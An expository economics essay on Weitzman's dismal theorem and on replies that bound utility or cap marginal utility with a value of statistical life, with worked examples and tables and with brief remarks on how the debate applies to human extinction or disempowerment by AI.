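# Bounded utility and capped values of life as replies to the dismal theorem when the catastrophe is human extinction by AI

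## The dismal theorem and what a bound does to it

The economist Martin Weitzman presented the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He studied disasters that are improbable but have no known upper limit on their size. He showed that, on assumptions economists routinely use, the value of a little extra security against such a disaster has no upper limit either. This is awkward for cost-benefit analysis, which weighs a policy's cost against its expected gains, because an infinite gain justifies any cost.

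Weitzman and the economists who answered him were writing about climate change. Their main reply was that the infinity comes from how the standard formulas treat consumption close to zero. It disappears if the worst outcome is only finitely bad, or if a society puts only a finite price on its own survival. The same argument now matters for artificial intelligence. Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans, and economists have begun to estimate how much it would be worth paying to lower that risk. It is not obvious that a reply meant for a collapse in living standards also works for human extinction.

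### Utility, risk aversion and fat tails

Economists represent how well off a person is with a utility function U(c), which assigns a number to each level of consumption c, the goods and services the person uses. Marginal utility, U′(c), is the gain in utility from one more small unit of consumption. It normally falls as consumption rises, so an extra hundred dollars helps a poor person more than a rich one. This also makes people averse to risk, because losing a given amount lowers their utility by more than gaining the same amount would raise it.

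The standard family of utility functions has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), with marginal utility U′(c) = c^(−η).

The coefficient of relative risk aversion, η, sets how steeply marginal utility falls as consumption rises. A common choice is η = 2, which reduces the formulas to U = −1/c and U′ = 1/c². (The minus sign has no significance, since only differences between utilities count.) If today's consumption is 1, utility is −1 today, −2 at half of today's consumption, and −100 at a hundredth of it, where an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times what it is worth today. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls to minus infinity for any η above 1, and marginal utility rises to infinity for any η above 0.

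Economists value an uncertain future by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Whether this sum is finite depends on how fast the probabilities of terrible outcomes shrink compared with how fast their badness grows. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

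The MIT economist Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two distributions for global warming by the end of the century, both set so that the chance of 4.5°C or more is about one in ten. One is exponential, which he counts as thin-tailed, and the other is a Pareto distribution, whose tail follows a power law. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.67 per cent on the exponential curve and 4.1 per cent on the Pareto curve. For at least 20°C, the figures are 0.0045 per cent and 1.7 per cent, a ratio of nearly 400. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which curve is right, because observations come from the middle of a distribution and these two differ in the tail.

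### What Weitzman proved

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1 and future consumption c is uncertain. The central quantity is the stochastic discount factor,

M = βU′(c)/U′(1),

where β, a number between 0 and 1, scales down the future. Its expected value E[M] is a price. Suppose a person gives up a small amount ε today and receives a small amount δ in the future, for certain. The person loses εU′(1) and expects to gain δβE[U′(c)]. The exchange leaves them exactly as well off when ε/δ = E[M], so E[M] is the most present consumption anyone would pay, per unit, for a sure extra unit later. With CRRA utility M equals βc^(−η), or βe^(−ηy) if y stands for the logarithm of future consumption.

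Suppose y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then E[M] = β·exp(−ημ + ½η²s²), which is finite. Much of applied economics uses formulas of this kind, in which s is a known number. In practice, economists have to estimate s from n observations and their prior beliefs. Weitzman represents prior belief by giving each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k), a form that does not depend on the units of measurement. Larger values of k put less weight on large values of s.

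When the analyst averages the normal distribution over all the values of s that the evidence leaves open, the result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. For very low y, its density falls only as a power law, |y|^(−(n+k)). This is because each observation contributes a factor of 1/s to the likelihood and the prior contributes k more such factors, so large values of s become less credible only as a power of s, and no finite amount of data rules them out.

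The theorem follows from setting this against marginal utility. Place a floor D under consumption and hold marginal utility at D^(−η) for every outcome below it, so that E[M] is finite. Then, for any given n and k,

E[M] → ∞ as D → 0.

(In the original, the limit is taken over λ, a rate of exchange between consumption and the risk of civilization's end, from which Weitzman derives the floor.) Far out in the tail, each outcome contributes its probability density, about |y|^(−(n+k)), times its marginal utility, e^(η|y|). An exponential eventually outgrows any power. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, and leaving constants aside, the product is about 0.002 at y = −5, 0.05 at y = −10 and 23,000 at y = −20. More data moves the point where the product starts to grow further out but cannot remove it. With a normal distribution of known spread s, the density shrinks like e^(−y²/2s²), which is eventually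 faster than the exponential grows, so the contributions fall toward zero.

The proof extends beyond the bell curve and CRRA utility. It covers a very general class of starting distributions, as long as their scale is unknown, and any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption falls to zero.

The sum diverges because of outcomes in which consumption is too low for anyone to survive, so the formula no longer describes any person's life. A value of y = −10 means consumption at one part in 22,000 of today's level, and y = −20 means about two parts in a billion.

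Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, challenges the statistical half of the argument. He points out that the principle of maximum entropy, another respected rule for representing ignorance, gives a prior for s that leads to a thin tail. But he does not think this solves the problem, because expected utility is still minus infinity for every η of 1 or more if there is any positive probability that consumption is exactly zero. This simpler argument does not need a fat tail, and it is the more troubling one for extinction risks if extinction counts as zero consumption.

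### A worked example

If utility has no lower bound, expected utility can be minus infinity. For example, suppose that η = 2 and that future consumption is 2^(−n) with probability 2^(−n), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Utility at the nth outcome is −2^n, so each outcome adds −1 to expected utility, and the infinitely many outcomes sum to minus infinity. This is the St Petersburg game with losses in place of winnings. In the original, a gamble pays 2^n with probability 2^(−n), so its expected winnings are infinite, although nobody would pay much to play. As Millner recounts, the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that some version of the puzzle exists for every unbounded utility function.

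Suppose instead that utility can never fall below −1,000. The first nine outcomes are unaffected and add −9. The rest, with a combined probability of 1/512, now count as −1,000 each and together add about −1.95. Expected utility is about −10.95. If the limit is −1,000,000, the same calculation gives about −20.9. Making the worst case a thousand times worse adds only about ten to the expected loss. In this example, a bound seems to solve the problem fully, since even a very bad guess about its level changes the result little.

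By contrast, the terms of expected marginal utility, the quantity in the theorem, double at each step. Marginal utility at the nth outcome is 4^n, and multiplying it by the probability gives 2^n. With a consumption floor of 2^(−10), about a thousandth of today's consumption, the total is 3,070. With a floor of 2^(−20), about a millionth, it is roughly 3.1 million. The table gives both quantities for four floors.

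| Consumption floor | Expected utility | Expected marginal utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−5), about 1/32 | −6 | 94 |
| 2^(−10), about a thousandth | −11 | 3,070 |
| 2^(−20), about a millionth | −21 | 3.1 million |
| 2^(−30), about a billionth | −31 | 3.2 billion |

In the last column, the price of future consumption depends almost entirely on the floor. Lowering the floor by a factor of a thousand raises the price by a factor of about a thousand.

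Expected marginal utility can be infinite even when expected utility is finite. Pindyck assumes that warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1+T) of its normal level. With η = 2, expected marginal utility, which measures the value of a sure unit of consumption, is 13 under his exponential distribution and infinite under his Pareto distribution. Utility in that model is −(1+T), and average warming is 2°C under the exponential distribution and 3°C under the Pareto, so expected utility differs only modestly, at −3 and −4.

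Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simplified version of the theorem to show when this happens. The probability density of consumption near zero falls as a power of consumption, c^m. Expected utility is then finite if η is below m + 2, and expected marginal utility only if η is below m + 1. Nordhaus concludes that a fat tail causes the problem only if it is very fat or people are very risk-averse. This threat is weaker than Weitzman's original one, in which the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. That makes the tail so much fatter that expected marginal utility is infinite for any η above zero.

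A lower bound on utility does not by itself bound marginal utility. Take η = ½, so that U = 2√c, which is never below zero, and let consumption be 4^(−n) with probability 2^(−n). Expected utility is two thirds. But marginal utility is 2^n, so each outcome adds 1 to expected marginal utility, which is therefore infinite. Millner traces the general point to Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1974 that a rising, concave utility function with a lower bound has finite expected utility whenever expected consumption is finite, even if marginal utility at zero is infinite. Guaranteeing that E[M] is finite for every such distribution requires the further assumption that marginal utility stays finite too.

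Pindyck reads an infinite E[M] as implying that society should give up close to 100 per cent of GDP. That seems too quick, because E[M] is the price of only the first tiny unit of certain future consumption. Millner reports the objection of Horowitz and Lange, and of Karp, that an infinite price for the first unit proves only that one should buy more than a tiny amount. In the example above, with η = 2 and β = 1, suppose a society can move consumption into the future with certainty. Each unit it moves raises the minimum that future consumption can fall to, and the best amount to move is about 37 per cent of present consumption.

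Millner is nonetheless reluctant to dismiss the theorem on these grounds. I think that is fair as far as the mathematics goes, because the objection depends on the transfer being certain. If spending only makes catastrophe less likely and leaves some of the fat tail in place, expected utility can remain minus infinity at every level of spending short of everything.

### Two ways out

Neither side takes the infinity literally. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, grants that no real society would pay all of its output to remove a risk, but he argues that the size of the cap then determines the answer. The replies differ in the kind of limit they propose and the kind of evidence that could support it.

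One reply concerns the shape of the utility function. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as "extremely but not infinitely undesirable", which bounds utility from below. Pindyck instead limits marginal utility, which he says should become very large, but not infinite, as people approach starvation. Either limit can make the answer finite even if no one knows exactly where the limit lies. As the table shows, though, how much the exact level matters differs greatly between a limit on utility and a limit on marginal utility.

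The other reply starts from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. Economists infer it from choices in which people accept slightly higher risks of death in return for money or convenience, and in US policy it is about $10 million per death averted. If individuals put a finite price on small risks to their own lives, a society might put a finite price on small risks to its own survival. Unlike a purely mathematical bound, this reply requires an actual number, which raises the questions of whose choices reveal the price and whether it should include people not yet born.

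The two replies are often combined, because a price on survival can be used to set the bound. Pindyck proposes that marginal utility might level off at the value of a statistical life, or at some large multiple of it if the catastrophe would also end future generations. But someone could accept that extinction is only finitely bad and still reject every attempt to infer how bad it is from the wages of people in dangerous jobs.

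### Early mentions of machine catastrophe

From the start, Weitzman counted "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen "nightmare scenarios" that might rival climate change at their worst. Others include biotechnology, asteroids, pandemics and nuclear proliferation. He allowed that each may deserve its own application of the theorem. He felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change, but called this perhaps little more than raw intuition, and he argued the point only for genetically modified crops and asteroids. In his model's terms, n + k is high for both, because natural selection has already tried countless mutations and there is a record of asteroid orbits and past collisions. He made no such argument about computers, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for machines more capable than any that exist.

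On the other side of the debate, Nordhaus concluded a draft he circulated in May 2010 by mentioning "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids as an exotic possibility that warrants careful attention to tail events. The phrase describes survival without freedom, which is closer to permanent disempowerment than to extinction. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) lists in its references *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's book about machines overtaking human intelligence. However, the mathematics in both the 2009 model and the 2010 draft measures how bad an outcome is only by how far consumption falls.

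## The case that bounding utility answers the theorem

### The killer asteroid

Nordhaus illustrates the objection with an asteroid that has a tiny probability of hitting the Earth and driving consumption to zero. Deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under CRRA utility with η above 1, any positive probability of impact makes expected utility minus infinity, whereas paying for the deflection leaves society poorer but with finite utility. Society would therefore pay even if the probability were 10^(−1,000,000), and would refuse only a price that took everything it had.

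The example has no fat tail and its probabilities are known, so it counts against only the utility function. Nordhaus proposes to fix the problem by putting a lower bound on utility.

A bound on utility removes the absurd cases without making society indifferent to risks of ordinary size, as a rough calculation shows. With η = 2, suppose that deflection costs a tenth of world consumption, which lowers utility from −1 to about −1.11. If an impact has a utility of −L, removing a probability p of it gains p(L − 1), so deflection is worthwhile when L is above roughly 1 + 0.11/p. At a probability of 10^(−10), L would have to exceed a billion. At 10^(−1,000,000), L would have to be a number with about a million digits, which is far larger than any value someone would reach by judging how bad extinction is. But at a probability of one per cent, L only has to exceed about 12, and a utility of −12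 is that of living on a twelfth of today's consumption.

Nordhaus first published his critique in 2009. *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, an article in Reason magazine on the dispute, contrasts the $10 trillion with the about $4 million a year that humanity was then spending to find and track dangerous asteroids. The asteroid budget is weaker evidence than the thought experiment, because it may be small through neglect as easily as through considered judgement.

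### Why expected utility needs a bound

The problem with unbounded utility is much older than climate economics. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed to solve the St Petersburg puzzle by valuing winnings at the logarithm of wealth, which makes the expected utility of the game finite. Menger responded by raising the prizes. In the "Super St Petersburg" game, as the blog post *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities* explains, each prize is the exponential of the original one, so taking logarithms gives back the original prizes and the expected utility is infinite again.

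Menger's recipe works for any utility function without an upper limit. For every n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2^n, and a game can offer that prize with probability 2^(−n). If utility has no lower limit, the same recipe produces losses. With logarithmic utility, the CRRA case of η = 1, the game can set consumption to e^(−2^n) with probability 2^(−n). A milder unbounded function only requires a more extreme game.

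Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, point out that lotteries with infinite expected utility contradict the axioms from which economists derive expected utility. Under one of these axioms, continuity, if Y is better than Z and Z is better than X, then a gamble between Y and X is still better than Z when the chance of X is small enough. If X has an expected utility of minus infinity, the gamble is worse than Z however small the chance of X. In the asteroid example, X is the impact, Z is paying for deflection, and Y is keeping the money and escaping the impact. The society that pays for deflection however unlikely the impact therefore violates continuity, which its use of expected utility depends on.

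Leonard Savage's axioms, which cover people who have to form their own probabilities, imply that utility is bounded above and below. Savage seems not to have realized this at first. According to Arrow and Priebsch, he called a bound reasonable but mathematically awkward in the 1954 edition of his book, and acknowledged only in a footnote to the second edition that his own postulates required one. Menger did not consider a bound a satisfactory solution, and conjectured that people underestimate small probabilities.

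Someone convinced that extinction is infinitely bad could give up the continuity axiom. But they could then no longer use expected utility to choose between two plans that both leave some risk of extinction, because both would score minus infinity. Pindyck imagines a world with twelve potential catastrophes, each worth 10 per cent of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. No society can spend 120 per cent of its GDP, so it has to choose which to avoid. If all twelve were infinitely bad, removing eleven would score no better than removing none.

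Arrow's 1974 result requires less than Savage's axioms do, because it needs no upper bound on utility. A concave utility function never rises above any of its tangents, so U(c) is at most U(1) + U′(1)(c − 1). If expected consumption is finite, the expected value of that line is also finite, and expected utility cannot exceed it. The lower bound on utility keeps expected utility from being negative infinity.

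Arrow and Priebsch show that relative risk aversion must fall to zero as consumption does if marginal utility at zero consumption is also to be finite, which would keep the price E[M] finite. If relative risk aversion instead stayed above some positive number e, marginal utility would grow without limit, at least as fast as c^(−e). Very poor people would therefore have to be almost indifferent between a sure amount and an even chance of half or one and a half times that amount. This is an odd assumption about people close to starvation, though less odd if none of the three amounts would keep anyone alive.

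### Whether history shows a thin enough tail

The alternative to bounding utility is to rule out the distributions that cause the problem. Nordhaus suggests testing whether a tail matters by repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events and checking whether the best policy converges. Suppose a planner keeps buildings 100 metres from a fault line because of the once-in-a-century earthquake. Adding the once-in-a-millennium earthquake might barely change that distance. But if the right distance kept growing without limit, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there would be no best policy. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance, and he looked for signs of it in economic history.

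His condition for it is easy to misapply because two different exponents can describe the same tail. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^m, the probability that consumption falls below c is proportional to c^(m+1). Here m is the density exponent and a = m + 1 is the tail exponent. The earlier limits on η are therefore m + 2 = a + 1 for expected utility and m + 1 = a for expected marginal utility.

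Nordhaus collected ten-year changes in output per head for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, a total of 6,543 overlapping observations. Output per head fell by more than half in 1.1 per cent of country-years. He estimated an exponent of 4.22 for all declines of more than about 15 per cent, and 2.36 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70 per cent. He reasons that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than the values economists normally observe.

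But the exponents he measured are slopes of the cumulative distribution, which makes them tail exponents, and he puts them into the formula for the density exponent. With a tail exponent of 3, expected marginal utility is already infinite at η = 3. With 2.36, an η of 2.4 makes it infinite, and Pindyck gives 1.5 to 4 as the range in the macroeconomic and finance literatures. Expected utility, however, stays finite up to an η of 3.36 even with the fatter tail, 2.36.

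The record, corrected or not, consists of wars, revolutions and commodity busts that a large part of each population survived. It does not show how the curve continues from a 70 per cent loss to a total one, and no comparable series exists for disasters caused by machines. For extinction, then, the critics have to rely on the utility function.

### Pindyck's cap

Pindyck leaves the fat tail in place and limits marginal utility. In his model, marginal utility at T degrees of warming is (1+T)² when η = 2. He lets it rise along this curve up to some temperature, then holds it constant at either that level or a multiple of it. The multiple allows for deaths and for the loss of future generations. For example, if the curve stops at 15°C and the multiple is two, marginal utility is at most 512 times today's.

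With any such cap, expected marginal utility is finite under both his thin-tailed exponential distribution and his fat-tailed Pareto distribution. It can even be higher under the exponential. The table applies his formulas to three caps.

| Warming at which the cap applies | Thin tail, multiple of 1 | Fat tail, multiple of 1 | Thin tail, multiple of 3 | Fat tail, multiple of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
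| 5°C (consumption down to 1/6) | 10.4 | 7.9 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| 10°C (1/11) | 12.6 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 22.7 |
| 15°C (1/16) | 13.0 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 29.7 |

Pindyck finds that the thin-tailed exponential distribution justifies more spending than the fat-tailed Pareto for every cap up to nearly 10°C if the multiple is 1, and up to 6°C if it is 3. When a low cap makes 20°C no worse than 5°C, the likelihood of moderately bad outcomes matters more than that of extreme ones, and the exponential makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. Both distributions give the same chance of 4.5°C or more, but the exponential gives a 36 per cent chance of at least 2°C, against 23 per cent for the Pareto.

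The result is sensitive to small changes in the thin-tailed curve. When Pindyck raises that curve's average warming from 2°C to 3°C to match the Pareto's, the range in which it justifies more spending than the Pareto does widens greatly. With a multiple of 1, his formulas put the upper end of the range at about 26°C, where consumption is below 4 per cent of normal. Raising η from 2 to 3 narrows the range somewhat.

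Extreme outcomes can still matter in Pindyck's analysis. If the cap applies only at 15°C and the multiple is 3, the fat tail more than doubles the value of prevention, as the last row shows. He thinks that knowing a distribution is fat-tailed settles little by itself, and that a serious threat people can do something about justifies action whether or not its tail is fat. For extinction, which row applies depends on how much worse the end of humanity is than severe poverty, and his model takes that as an input.

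### A smooth bound

Pindyck's cap puts a kink in the curve of marginal utility. Millner prefers a smooth function that is common in finance, with harmonic absolute risk aversion (HARA):

U(c) = ζ(ν + c/η)^(1−η).

The constant ζ sets the scale and is negative when η is above 1, so that utility rises with consumption. The important parameter is ν. Apart from scale, the function is CRRA utility for a person who always has an extra ην units of consumption, so it is plain CRRA when ν is zero. If ν is positive, utility and marginal utility are both finite at zero consumption, so a positive probability of zero consumption does not make the expected value of either infinite.

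Millner tests the HARA function with η = 4 and assumes that the logarithm of consumption follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that it has no mean. The expected discount factor, M, falls by a factor of about 10^8 as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes as ν rises further. He suggests that a HARA function with ν above 1 might be a good replacement for CRRA.

The cause is the limit on marginal utility. At zero consumption, marginal utility is (1 + 1/(ην))^η times its level today. With η = 4, that is 4 billion times for ν = 0.001 and only 2.4 times for ν = 1. For each ν, the next table gives M (for a standard Cauchy distribution and β = 1), relative risk aversion at today's consumption, and the utility lost if consumption falls to zero. Under HARA, relative risk aversion at today's consumption is 1/(ν + 1/η), not η. The utility loss is converted into units of today's consumption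 at today's marginal utility.

| ν | Relative risk aversion today | Value of losing all consumption | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.98 | 5.3 million | 180 million |
| 0.01 | 3.85 | 6,100 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The parameter values that keep M stable are hard to accept. For any ν above 1, relative risk aversion today is below 1 whatever the value of η, and so falls outside the range Pindyck reports. At ν = 1, a society would give up only about 1.6 per cent of its consumption to remove a one per cent chance of losing everything.

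Setting ν at 0.25 looks better. It implies ordinary risk aversion today and an M of 3.5, so a bounded function can fit normal behaviour and still give a modest M. The difficulty is at the top of the table, where lowering ν from 0.01 to 0.001 raises M about 6,000-fold but changes risk aversion today only from 3.85 to 3.98. No study of savings or insurance could detect that change in risk aversion, so evidence from everyday choices can leave M almost entirely undetermined.

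Weitzman objects that bounds of this kind are arbitrary. Millner replies that CRRA is no less arbitrary, because the axioms of expected utility do not single out any utility function. He suspects that economists have come to treat a convenient tool as a theory of what is good for society. That seems right, and it means there is no special reason to use CRRA as the default near zero consumption, but it does not determine the value of ν.

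### Which small risks a bound lets one ignore

Millner also gives an argument that does not depend on ν. He says that a very low bound on utility can make expected utility hugely negative without changing which policy is best. He relies on a theorem from Chichilnisky's *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000). If utility is bounded and option x has higher expected utility than option y, then there is some probability ε above zero such that x remains better under any changes to the two options' outcomes in events whose total probability is below ε.

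The proof is short. Let B be the distance between the highest and lowest possible utility. Changing what happens on an event of probability ε can move the expected utility of each option by at most εB, and so the gap between them by at most 2εB. If x is ahead by Δ, its lead is safe whenever ε is below Δ/2B. (Chichilnisky's own version uses the largest absolute utility K and arrives at Δ/6K, which is a little more cautious.)

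"Small enough" therefore depends on the bound and on the decision. If η = 2 and utility is limited to between −1,000 and 0, spending one per cent of consumption to remove a threat lowers utility by about 0.01, leaving the threat itself aside. By the theorem, threats with a probability below about five in a million then cannot change the decision, however terrible they are. This threshold falls to about five in a billion if the lower limit is −1,000,000, or if the limit stays at −1,000 but the measure costs a thousandth as much.

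So there is no single probability below which a bounded utility function makes catastrophes irrelevant, because for any probability, however low, some pair of options is close enough that it affects the choice between them. Millner writes that a bound, even a very low one, "dispatches with the dismal theorem entirely" as far as policy choice is concerned. This is correct about the infinity, but too strong if it means that policymakers can disregard the tail, because they first have to know B.

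The theorem guarantees little at the larger probabilities that people discuss in connection with AI. If the chance of extinction is one per cent, a ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the options differ by more than 2 per cent of the whole range of utility. On the scale from −1,000 to 0, that is a difference of 20, which is more than the utility lost by giving up 95 per cent of today's consumption.

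Chichilnisky drew the opposite lesson from her theorem. She considers expected utility's insensitivity to rare events a fault that biases cost-benefit analysis against projects to prevent catastrophes. Her alternative axioms require sensitivity to both rare and frequent events. They lead to a criterion that adds ordinary expected utility to a term that depends only on what happens in the far extremes. Her example is an electricity company that tries to maximize its expected output while minimizing the probability of a blackout.

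Her evidence for the bias is mixed. She notes that, by a simple calculation, losing all irrigation water and farm produce in the United States would lower GDP by at most 2.5 per cent. That is a good reason to distrust GDP as a measure of disaster, but it doesn't address how people should treat small probabilities. The new axioms also don't specify how much weight the extremes should get, so an analyst who adopts them has to choose that weight instead of a bound.

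### When individual bounds do not add up

All of this treats society as a single person. Millner, who favours bounded utility, also found that it can fail for a group, because the sum of utilities across individuals can be minus infinity even when each individual's utility is bounded.

In his example everyone has the same consumption c, but people differ in their aversion to risk. A person of type φ has utility

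U(c; φ) = −(b + c)^(−φ),

where b is a positive number shared by everyone. At zero consumption this is −b^(−φ), which is finite for each person. The types follow a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ, a single-peaked curve (for k above 1) whose tail is exponentially thin. Adding up over all types gives an average utility of −(1 + θ ln(b + c))^(−k), but only while the expression in brackets is positive. It reaches zero when consumption falls to

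c* = e^(−1/θ) − b,

and at or below that level the sum is minus infinity. If c* is positive, any probability of consumption below it makes expected social welfare minus infinity.

Let b = 0.1, θ = 1 and k = 2, so that the average φ is 2, and let today's consumption be 1. Then c* is about 0.27. Average utility is −0.83 today, −4.2 if consumption halves, and −143 if it falls to 30 per cent of today's level. A person with the average φ has a utility of only about −6 at 30 per cent, but people with very high φ dominate the average. At c* and below, average utility is minus infinity because, as φ rises, the number of people with that φ falls more slowly than their utility does.

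The example is in one respect stronger than the dismal theorem, because it has no fat tail, and the divergence happens at a level of consumption that people might survive. The usual economic argument for ignoring risk aversion in public projects assumes that risks are independent and can be spread over many people, so it does not apply to a global catastrophe, which hits everyone at once.

Millner concedes that the distribution of φ may not extend to infinity, that the example needs b to be below 1, which it may not be, and that the sum is finite in any real population. Among eight billion people drawn from this distribution, the most risk-averse would have a φ of around 26. But at zero consumption that person would have a utility of about −10^26, compared with −100 for someone with the average φ, so the total would still depend on a few people.

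He also accepts the objection that adding up individual utilities, a method from the economist John Harsanyi, may not be a sound basis for social choice. But he notes that a Rawlsian rule, which judges an outcome by the person worst off, would not avoid the problem, because when b + c is below 1, utility falls to minus infinity as φ rises without limit.

How much the example weakens the case depends on how one compares different people's utilities. A person's choices under risk reveal their utility function only up to an arbitrary scale, so an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each person's utility. If everyone's utility is scaled to run from −1 at zero consumption to 0 at unlimited consumption, the average cannot fall below −1 and the divergence disappears. If instead an extra unit of consumption today counts equally for everyone, which is closer to the practice of cost-benefit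 analysis, the divergence remains and begins slightly earlier, when consumption falls to about 30 per cent of today's.

Millner uses the result to argue that low asteroid budgets do not show that society as a whole would pay little, because the few people who set them are unlikely to include society's most risk-averse members. That reply holds if a few extremely cautious people can outweigh everyone else, but they cannot do so on a scale that gives each person the same range.

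## Weitzman's reply that the size of the cap then decides the answer

### The death floor

Weitzman used a value of life to cap the theorem before his critics proposed it. The cap appears in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007), more than a year before Nordhaus published his critique, and the 2009 article keeps it. Weitzman replies to the critics that the cap removes the infinity but makes the answer depend on the cap's size.

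The cap starts from a level of consumption D, for "death", below which nobody survives. Weitzman gives death a utility of zero and measures all other utilities from there:

U(c; D) = (c^(1−η) − D^(1−η))/(1−η) for c at or above D, and zero below it.

With η = 2, this is 1/D − 1/c. To find D, he asks how much extra consumption would compensate a person for a small risk of death. If today's consumption is 1 and the risk is q, the compensation A(q) satisfies

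(1 − q)·U(1 + A(q); D) = U(1; D).

The parameter λ is the rate at which A(q) rises with q when q is close to zero. Differentiating the equation shows that λ equals U(1; D), the gap in utility between living at today's level and being dead, in units of today's consumption. Solving for D gives

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

With η = 2, this reduces to D = 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman roughly estimates the value of a statistical life at 100 times consumption per person, so λ is about 100 and D is about 0.01. If λ is 1,000, D is about 0.001.

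Robert Hall and Charles Jones had already used essentially the same utility function to explain health spending, and Weitzman adopts their estimate of η = 2. He also links λ to "fear of ruin", a measure that Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced in 1977 for people who gamble with their whole fortune.

The formula allows large values of λ only if η is above 1. With η = ½, utility at zero consumption is only 2 units below its level today, so λ cannot exceed 2. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to bound utility from below just by choosing a low η. If death is equivalent to consuming nothing, such a function makes the loss from death far smaller than the value people place on their own lives.

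The two versions of the theorem treat outcomes below the floor differently. In 2009 Weitzman held marginal utility there at D^(−η), but in 2007 he set it to zero, which assumes that extra consumption has no value to the dead. Extinction itself therefore adds nothing to the price of future consumption, E[M], in the 2007 version. E[M] still grows without limit in both versions, because outcomes just above the floor are enough to produce that result. In the 2007 version, the whole effect comes from those outcomes, in which people barely survive.

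### The value of statistical civilization

Weitzman compares a society that spends money to make its own demise less likely with a person who gives up some consumption to lower their risk of death. He thinks this comparison is better than the alternatives, though he doesn't find it natural. In his words, λ represents something like "the value of statistical civilization as we know it", or perhaps of all life on Earth.

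Weitzman thinks the ordinary value of a statistical life may be much too small to set the cap. It measures what people will pay to reduce the risk of a single death in a world that otherwise carries on. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) expects avoiding the "death of humanity" to be worth more, perhaps considerably more, but does not estimate how much. His λ of 1,000 is only an example. Even for the worst climate catastrophe, he hopes at best for accuracy to within a factor of ten.

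At high values of λ, D is hard to interpret as a starvation level. One per cent of $50,000, the average American income that Weitzman uses, is $500 a year, and some of the world's poorest people live on about that much. At λ = 1,000 the floor is $50 a year, which would not keep anyone alive. By then D only represents how bad the end of civilization is, and facts about nutrition can't help to set it.

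Ignoring the tail also amounts to choosing a value of λ. Weitzman complains that the few climate models that considered severe damage typically stopped at a modest loss, such as 25 per cent of consumption. A 25 per cent loss puts D at three quarters. With η = 2, the formula gives a λ of one third, which means that a society would value its survival at four months' consumption.

### More data against a higher cap

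For any fixed λ, as observations accumulate, the estimated probability of consumption near the floor eventually becomes too small to matter, and E[M] approaches its true value. But however much data an economist has, there is always some larger λ at which the tail dominates again. Mathematicians call this non-uniform convergence. A sceptic can therefore always ask what would happen if the cutoff were lower, and the data alone can't settle the matter.

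For example, suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve centred on today's level, and the spread in the data is 1 (with η = 2, k = 1 and β = 1). If the true spread were known to be 1 and there were no floor, E[M] would be 7.4. The table shows how much outcomes at or below the floor add to E[M] when the spread is only an estimate.

| λ | 10 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
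| 100 | 4.9 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 0.0002 |
| 1 million | 38,000 | less than a trillionth |

The choice of λ determines the answer with ten observations, but with a hundred, raising λ from 100 to a million makes the contribution smaller, because the probability of reaching the floor falls faster than marginal utility rises. The contribution eventually starts to grow again, but λ would have to reach a value nobody would defend, about 10^56, before it returned to 1.

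The theorem is therefore true for any amount of data but matters in practice only when relevant data are scarce. Weitzman accepts that conventional analysis works when n + k, his measure of evidence and prior knowledge, is large relative to λ. He claims that n + k is small for extreme climate change, which has no close precedent.

### The price of removing a given risk

E[M] is the price of a sure unit of future consumption, which is not the same as the value of preventing extinction. The same utility function gives that value too. Suppose society faces a probability q of extinction and can remove it by giving up a share w of its consumption. With η = 2, expected utility is (1 − q)λ if it does nothing and 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) if it pays. The two are equal when 1/(1 − w) = 1 + qλ, so the most it would pay is

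w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

Weitzman gives one numerical example, with q at 0.005 and λ at 1,000, so qλ is 5 and w is five sixths, which matches his figure of 83 per cent of consumption. If λ is 100, the value he uses for an individual life, qλ is 0.5 and w is 33 per cent. The choice of η makes less difference, since raising it to 3 changes the two results to 70 and 29 per cent.

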